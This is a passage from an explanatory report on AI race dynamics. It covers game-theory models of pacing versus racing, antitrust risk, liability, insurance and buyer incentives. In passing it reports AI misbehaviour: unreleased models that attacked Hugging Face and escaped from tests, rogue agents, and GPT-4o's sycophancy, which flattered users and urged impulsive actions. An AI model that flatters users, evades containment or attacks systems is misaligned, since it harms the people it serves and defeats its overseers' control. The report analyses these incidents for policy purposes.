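The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study such responses in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster cannot happen while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either passes it,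 both face a risk of disaster that may rise as the more capable firm gets further beyond it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Progress at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a yearly rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β* a year. If both keep to the threshold's speed *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but the firms run no risk.

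Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. They discount future profits at a rate *r*, and racing brings a constant hazard *λ*. If each now earns 1 a year, the two options are worth

pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

Both firms prefer pacing, or are indifferent, if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. With *g* = 0.5 and *α* − *β* = 4% a year, it is 2% a year. If the hazard rises during the race, *λ* is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

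This condition describes a shared preference, and the firms may still end up racing. Consider a firm at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* and gets no slowdown from its rival in return. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 10% and *β* is 6%, the three regions are:

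| Effective hazard per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Only racing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 5% | Only pacing |

The middle region resembles a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both remain safe. If the rival keeps racing, the first firm ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make a firm refuse to slow down if it expects its rival to keep racing.

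Greater danger encourages restraint in this model, whereas in Tan's it could leave developers racing at an expected loss. The difference is that here one firm's slowdown can lead the other to slow down. Faster safety progress also helps, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. At *g* = 0.75, the firms in the example would prefer pacing at a hazard of only 1%. But if both firms are already far beyond the threshold, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up a lot of growth while the danger continues.

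The figure of 2% depends on the modest growth rate in the example. If racing raised both firms' profits by 20% a year, they would prefer pacing only at a hazard of 10% a year or more. The firms also count only their own profits, so at a hazard of 1% a year they would rather race, even though the chance of disaster within 50 years would be 39%. In the example, no third firm can overtake the two that slow down, and safety advances at the same rate however little they spend on it.

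### Progress that rivals cannot see

Each firm in the basic model sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm keeps each new AI model internal for a fixed time before release. The AI model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after release, so a firm can race in secret until then. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices, and the rival cannot eliminate that lead by racing in response.

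With the numbers above, a discount rate of 10% and a constant hazard, the paper's formulas give the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 2.1% | 5 months |
| 2.5% | 2.2 years |
| 3% | 4.8 years |

Above 5%, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm would slow down even if its rival raced. Below 2%, pacing cannot survive at all. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the firms only slightly prefer pacing. The problem may be worse in practice than the formulas suggest, since a company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, and such models have already escaped from tests.

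Outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag, but only if rivals learned from their reports how capable the company's unreleased models are. An audit that checked only whether a company followed its own safety procedures would not shorten it.

In the 2013 race model, by contrast, public knowledge of capabilities usually increased the risk. Developers could use the information to judge how many safety precautions to skip. They could not use it to reward a rival's restraint, because they chose only once.

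### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out more generally what makes cooperation likely. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, which leaves companies free to compete in other ways. Suppose a developer gets *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone does not, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

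*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of their five conditions changes one of these quantities:

- High trust: *p* is high.
- Shared upside: *a* is high, so mutual cooperation pays well.
- Low exposure: *b* is not too low, so a developer loses little if it cooperates alone.
- Low advantage: *c* is low, so there is little to gain by exploiting a cautious rival.
- Shared downside: *d* is low, so everyone suffers if nobody cooperates.

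In the earlier stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, a developer had to be more than 75% sure that its rival would slow down for slowing down to be the better choice. If mutual racing were worth 1 instead of 3, it would only have to be more than 50% sure.

Shared downside is probably the condition that held best in 2026. After unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. But outsiders would bear much of the damage from such an attack.

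Rival developers could also share some benefit from slowing down. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

Low advantage, meaning that a developer gains little by racing while others wait, was the condition furthest from holding. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading developers are close together, as they were in 2026. AI was also speeding up AI research, so a developer that raced while others waited might have been able to turn a small lead into a large one.

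The evidence on exposure and trust was mixed. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced a six-week delay, which suggests that a short delay by one company costs it little, but a year's delay might cost far more. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a statement calling for government help to slow automated AI development. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their support for a slowdown gives rivals some reassurance, but employees do not decide how fast their companies develop AI.

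### The calls to pace the frontier

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. He argued that developers should slow the improvement of AI without stopping it, and proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
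3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Other leaders responded quickly. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call. These replies may have made each company more inclined to expect that the others would hold back, which matters when racing and pacing are both equilibria. But none of the replies set a speed, and only the promise about evaluators was easy to check.

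President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access among the accord's voluntary standards, and reports plans for a ten-person oversight board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

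Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord also covers internal controls and board-level oversight. Its auditors could make secret racing harder if they reported on unreleased models. But the Accord does not limit developers' speed, as Gan points out, so the auditors would have no agreed pace to check.

Experience in other industries suggests that voluntary schemes work better when a regulator backs them. Askell and colleagues write that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plants inspect one another, has a better reputation than the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They suggest this may be because the nuclear scheme has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties.

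Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar objection to Amodei's first step. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that cheats is punished without a regulator, because its rival returns to full speed. This partly answers Karpf's objection, but the punishment restarts the race and puts everyone else in danger.

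Amodei moved closer to his critics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) by outlining legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed limits. He also described how competition can promote safety. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company, though the mechanism is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei concedes that it works best for a leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

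### Who gains from a slower race

Some critics suspect that pacing would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece about an earlier Amodei essay, compares his safety proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that it keeps generic drugs off the market. Trump was suspicious for the opposite reason, asking why industry leaders wanted rules that he said could bankrupt them.

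A company's self-interest does not make its proposal wrong, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model self-interest sustains pacing. But in their pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by waiting for the follower to catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that means every company keeps its present position, a follower has much less reason to join. Even an arrangement that suited both firms in the model could be used to keep out a third, so the critics are right to ask how a speed limit would affect new entrants.

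### When the law penalises restraint

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that public statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules.

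The lawsuit's claims are allegations, but the legal risk was already known. Three months earlier, Felstead (2026) had explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause could look like one. A court that did weigh the benefits might still refuse to count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, because the law presumes that competition produces better results. That presumption conflicts with arguments about AI races, which often take the harm from competition as given.

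Felstead also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would help prove that an agreement existed. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still halt another's work. Even a company that expected to win in court might want to avoid years of litigation and the threat of triple damages.

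Competition law can make a joint slowdown expensive for AI developers, much as Sweden made pollution expensive for its power stations. In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing is worth 3. If the talks needed to agree on restraint expose each developer to an expected legal cost of more than 1, racing becomes the better choice even for a developer that is certain its rival will hold back.

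In theory, developers could avoid this by pacing without an agreement. Each would watch the other and choose its own speed, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. But when racing and pacing are both equilibria, rivals that are already racing need a reason to expect each other to slow down, and the obvious way to provide one is to talk.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies need not wait for a waiver to begin work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. His concern is reasonable, since companies could use safety talks as cover for ordinary collusion. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. Constantin reports that companies in Europe cannot request a comparable waiver because the European Union abolished individual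 exemptions in 2004.

A law that set a common rule would largely remove the legal risk of slowing down together, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. It would also add a penalty for racing, and both changes would shift the payoffs toward restraint. In June, Felstead thought such a law was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

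## Liability and insurance as changes to the payoffs

A common rule tells developers what they may do. Liability leaves the choice to them but makes them pay for the harm they cause, so a developer deciding how much safety to buy has to count losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident with a new product would cost strangers $1 billion:

| Safety spending | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Spending plus harm |
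|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $20 million | 5% | $50 million | $70 million |
| $50 million | 1% | $10 million | $60 million |
| $100 million | 0.5% | $5 million | $105 million |

A developer that never pays for accidents spends nothing on safety. One that pays for all of them spends $50 million and stops there because another $50 million would prevent only $5 million of expected harm.

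In a race, safety may also cost the developer its chance of winning. To see how liability changes that choice, suppose the winner in the 2013 model must pay damages of *ℓ* if its AI causes a disaster, where 1 is the value of winning safely. Take *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, with no information about capabilities. Winning is now worth *s* − *ℓ*(1 − *s*) instead of *s*, and a small cut in safety *ε* costs (1 + *ℓ*)*ε*/*n* instead of *ε*/*n*. Balancing the two as before gives

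*s* = 1/*n* + *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*), capped at 1.

| Damages (*ℓ*) | Risk with two developers | Risk with five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 47% |
| 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Damages make winning through recklessness less attractive, and every developer is liable for them on the same terms, so a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage. Liability could in this way raise the minimum standard of safety, as Carlsmith suggests it may have done for medicines. But the table assumes that the winner always pays the damages in full.

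### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law, which lets people sue over injuries and other harm, usually requires a victim to prove that the defendant was negligent, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a person who blasts dynamite and a neighbour whose pet tiger bites someone's hand off. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law considers these activities abnormally dangerous. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

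Either rule can lead the developer in the first table to spend $50 million on safety, provided that courts recognise this as reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer that spends the money owes no damages if an accident still happens, so the remaining $10 million of expected harm falls on the victims. Suppose the product would earn $55 million before safety costs. The developer expects to make $5 million under negligence and releases the product, but under strict liability it would also have to pay for the remaining harm, so it expects to lose $5 million and doesn't release it. This difference matters in a race because the most important decision may be whether to build a system at all, or how soon, and courts rarely consider whether a careful company should have been in that business at all.

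Negligence is also hard to apply when nobody knows how to make a system safe. A developer that used the best available alignment methods might have taken reasonable care even if it knew the methods could fail. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main weaknesses in American law.

Strict liability has a drawback too. A company usually receives only part of the benefit its product brings to others, so if it pays for all of the harm, it may hold back a product that would do more good than harm.

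### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Neither rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, an expected cost of $10 billion. A company with $500 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, and it ignores the other 95% of the expected harm. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the company's expected loss by only $250 million, so the company would refuse to pay $1 billion for the precaution.

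Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worse for smaller companies. A start-up with $5 billion in assets would count only $5 million of the same $10 billion. Competition can worsen the problem, because a developer that expects to go bankrupt if it loses the race has little to fear from a judgment that would also bankrupt it. In the worst case, nobody would be alive to sue, which is why Tan combined his liability threshold with a deposit.

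Texas tried a remedy on a much smaller scale by requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about 6% of producers left the market, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, and that environmental outcomes improved. This is good evidence that limited assets had encouraged carelessness. But the Texas bonds covered damage that people could clean up and pay for, and no AI company could post a bond for $10 trillion.

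### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to an uninsurable disaster. Punitive damages are payments beyond the victim's losses, and American courts usually reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would use them to make developers pay for the risk they took as well as the harm that happened.

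In the example, the company ignores $9.5 billion of expected harm. Suppose its system also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that exposes the same danger. Punitive damages of $95 billion for that accident would add $9.5 billion to the company's expected costs, so it would take the whole risk into account, and it could afford to pay the damages. But if the chance of such an accident were only 1%, the damages would have to be $950 billion, almost twice the company's assets. The proposal therefore works best when smaller accidents are likely to happen before a disaster.

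In a reply to a reader, Weil explained that punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways to prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Libel by a chatbot would probably not meet this test. The attack on Hugging Face by unreleased models might, because better containment would help prevent both that kind of attack and a worse one.

Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the warning accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes making damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. That is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to estimate that correlation for a disaster that has never happened. Large damages would also give developers a strong reason to conceal near misses, especially those inside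 their own test environments.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises further objections. Suitable near misses may be hard to find, and the damages would send developers a noisy signal about which precautions to take. This use of punitive damages would also be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The US Supreme Court has indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's losses are constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, Weil's award in the example would be 950 times that amount.

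The victim of a smaller accident would still have to prove what caused it. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the developer that trained it, the company that deployed it and the person who gave it instructions, and each can blame the others. Even a strong case may not clarify the law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts establish few facts and set few precedents. A developer that settles loses money, but its rivals don't learn what a court would have expected of them.

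People who take these objections seriously can still want more liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to three researchers who consider tort law mainly a gap-filler until proper regulation arrives. Weil argues that tort law deals directly with the externality. His argument is strongest for harms that companies can pay for. For the largest harms, the gap-filler view seems more persuasive, because a regulator can stop a dangerous deployment before it hurts anyone.

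### Insurers as private regulators

Compulsory insurance is another way to collect the money early. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, premiums based on risk bring expected losses forward and spread them over time. This does not give the company more assets, but it pays while it still can, and its insurer has a reason to monitor it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a version of Weil's framework in which developers must carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase.

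Insurers can influence a company by charging less for safer practices, excluding certain uses, sending auditors or requiring a technical standard. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several precedents. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and state and local governments usually adopt its model codes. In 1959, American car insurers funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have shaped car design for decades.

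Insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer pays for its accidents. To prevent this, the insurer has to see how the company behaves. CSIS finds that insurers currently cannot verify which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safety controls exist.

A harder problem is that many AI losses may happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects ten a year, or $100 million. It will get more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500, so reserves of $200 million are almost always enough. Now suppose every customer uses the same AI model, and the only risk is a flaw that would affect them all. The average annual loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other, so it would need fifty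 times the reserves.

For unprecedented losses, insurers also lack the records they normally use to estimate probabilities, so they may charge a large margin for uncertainty or refuse to sell coverage. Similarly, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that uncertainty about tort liability in the United States in the 1980s left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and municipalities unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Stronger liability could therefore drive away the insurers meant to make it effective.

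### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Many older business policies cover AI losses by default because nobody thought to exclude them, but insurers have begun to do so. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three versions. One removes coverage for injury, property damage and advertising-related claims such as libel, and the other two remove only part of that coverage. The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion, which CSIS reports would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

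More than 60 insurance providers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved, however. AIG obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion, and an expert who helped write the standard versions told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. By November, Lucas (2026) was warning brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most of their clients had not checked.

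A few specialists, by contrast, sell AI coverage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that Munich Re has sold a performance warranty since 2018, which pays if a model becomes less accurate than promised. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies a system before insuring it, using a standard called AIUC-1 that involves thousands of simulated attacks. Armilla requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, while Testudo focuses on lawsuit risk. AIUC's certification and Armilla's assessments come closest to private regulation, because a customer has to meet a standard to get or keep its coverage.

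Insurance policies for AI risks have low limits. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of coverage for emerging AI risks in 2025, which would pay for 0.003% of a $10 trillion disaster. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors a catastrophic incident could exceed the available insurance. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

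There is less public information about prices. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that CSIS cites, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit coverage of generative AI. Insurers have little to base premiums on, since known losses range from 812 Canadian dollars for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's settlement.

Contracts also move losses away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap a customer's recovery at the amount it paid in the previous twelve months. CSIS describes other developers' terms as comparable, although several protect customers against copyright claims. A customer that uses a faulty model may therefore bear most of the loss. The contract does not bind third parties whom the model harms, so their right to sue matters more for the developer's incentives.

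Governments could insure AI risks that private insurers will not cover. The United States has supported nuclear operators in this way since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and CSIS recommends preparing a similar scheme for catastrophic AI losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that if a government could charge developers a fee based on their risk, the fee would involve less litigation than Weil's proposal and make it clearer to them what to fix. The fee would work much like Sweden's pollution charge, but it would depend on risk measurements that do not yet exist for AI. Government insurance without such a fee could make developers less careful.

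### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault if a defect injures someone, damages property or destroys personal data. A victim must normally prove the defect, but a court can presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Unless a member state has removed this defence, manufacturers are not liable if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence could free the manufacturer of a misaligned system from liability if no available test would have caught the problem.

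The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after AI agents caused incidents, some during testing. Incidents during testing are hard to fit under a directive about products, because the system may never have reached the market.

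US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. The policy therefore relies on law that courts have yet to develop.

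Lawsuits over chatbots are testing when AI developers are liable for harm. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. In a separate case over the death of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims could proceed against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided whether the app was defective. Such cases give developers a reason to protect vulnerable users but provide little evidence about misaligned agents. Insurance Journal reports that most AI litigation so far has concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination.

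*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one proposal in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help with proving who was at fault when an agent acts on its own. The bill also includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). But it is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

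Other proposals are narrower. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft reported in September would impose a duty of care on AI companies while overriding state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Criminal penalties could partly avoid the limited-assets problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money.

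### Rivals beyond the reach of the courts

Liability in one country can still reduce risk when a rival elsewhere escapes it, though it may do less. In the 2013 model with two developers, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each developer chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium when neither is liable. If only one would have to pay damages equal to the value of winning, the liable developer chooses 0.92 and the exempt one chooses 0.76, and the risk falls from 50% to 18%. The exempt developer takes more care because its rival's caution makes the race easier to win.

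The liable developer is worse off, because its chance of winning drops from 50% to 36%. It would have good reason to oppose the law or move abroad, and a government that feared losing to a foreign rival might side with the developer. The model also leaves out speed. Liability could delay a careful company's release without changing when another developer deploys a comparable system.

Courts can sometimes hold foreign developers liable. A company that sells in Europe or the United States often has assets there that a court can seize. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the new directive lets victims claim against its importer. But a court has little power over a developer that uses its system only in its own country, and even less over a foreign government.

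Liability is harder still to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The person who removes a model's safeguards may be anonymous or have no money, and the original developer can't recall the copies. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Making the original developer liable for every later use might stop some dangerous releases, but it could also stop harmless ones, and a developer in a country without such a rule could publish a similar model. CSIS points out that companies routinely refuse to work with suppliers that cannot prove they are insured, so insurance might still discourage businesses from using these models.

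## What buyers reward and punish

A developer can lose money on an unsafe product without being sued, because customers may stop buying it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a case where this pressure works fairly well. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, which use it to serve the public. A travel agency, for example, might use the model in a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, and the provider loses nothing directly.

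The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business decides how much extra safety training to pay for, using its own data.
4. The businesses decide how much to sell.

At each step, the companies take into account how the later steps will go.

### Why the businesses spend more than the provider

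A business with fewer accidents spends less on each sale, so it can sell more, partly at its rivals' expense. Suppose five businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical). Tsoy's formulas imply that when one of them gains a dollar of profit by being safer, its four rivals lose 57 cents in total. The industry gains only 43 cents, but the business bases its safety spending on the whole dollar, so it spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If the cost of accidents halves whenever safety data doubles, each business's model ends up with about 53% more safety data than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole.

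This is too much only if the goal is to maximize the companies' combined profits. In the same example, the best amount for companies and consumers together is slightly higher than what the companies choose, even without counting the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

More competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, however. If the number of businesses rises from two to five, the safety data behind each model falls by about 17%, as long as they still do some training of their own. Each business sells less, so it gains less from reducing the cost of accidents.

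The provider has a weaker incentive because a safer model saves every business some training, but the provider receives only the share of that saving it can win in bargaining. Suppose it wins half, the businesses pay a flat subscription, and the value of its data to them grows with the square root of the amount. The provider then collects a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to collect more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has invested. As long as the businesses do their own training, they make up the shortfall, so safety does not fall but costs more to achieve.

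Making the provider liable for part of the businesses' existing losses would not help in this model, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees. Competition between providers would lower fees but not change safety spending. However, the model leaves out the main reasons for recklessness in a race, since its providers don't race to be first and extra safety training never makes their AI systems less useful.

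Tsoy also limits the analysis to ordinary errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. The businesses in the model respond to accidents because they know roughly how often accidents happen and pay for them. If a type of disaster has never happened, businesses don't know how often to expect it, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Three conditions for pressure from buyers

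Buyers are most likely to make safety profitable if they can observe it, suffer the harm when it is missing, and can switch to another supplier. Three kinds of buyer meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Buyer | Can observe safety | Bears the harm | Can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Partly, through tests and audits | Most everyday failures | Yes, at some cost |
| Chatbot user | Poorly | Bad advice and lost privacy | Easily |
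| Defence department | Well, for its own tasks | Failed operations, but not harm to civilians | Yes, if rivals accept its terms |

Businesses are the buyers most like the customers in Tsoy's model. They can count an AI model's mistakes in their own work, and under developers' contracts they often bear the resulting losses. Switching is harder for a business that has built its systems around one AI model, but a large customer can plan for that.

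Businesses find it harder to judge what happens inside a developer, so some rely on outside audits. In January 2025, Anthropic was certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that buyers can require their suppliers to meet. AIUC requires simulated attacks before it insures a system, and these test a product more directly. Such requirements let a reliable supplier win business that a careless one cannot. But the ISO certification covers an organisation's procedures, so a buyer learns little from it about how often a particular model fails, and even a good test of a product may not cover dangers to people who never use it.

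### When users approve of the wrong thing

Users can easily switch chatbots, but they may not recognise a safety problem, and may even enjoy it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. The updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

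OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the update felt "slightly off", but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

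User approval therefore helped create the fault and then helped get it through the company's review, much as simulated audiences selected misleading text in El and Zou's experiment. Users also helped correct the mistake, because OpenAI looked at their feedback when it decided to withdraw the update. OpenAI later gave users' immediate approval less weight by promising to block releases over problems such as deception and unreliability even when users' reactions looked good.

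Experimental results differ on how much users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

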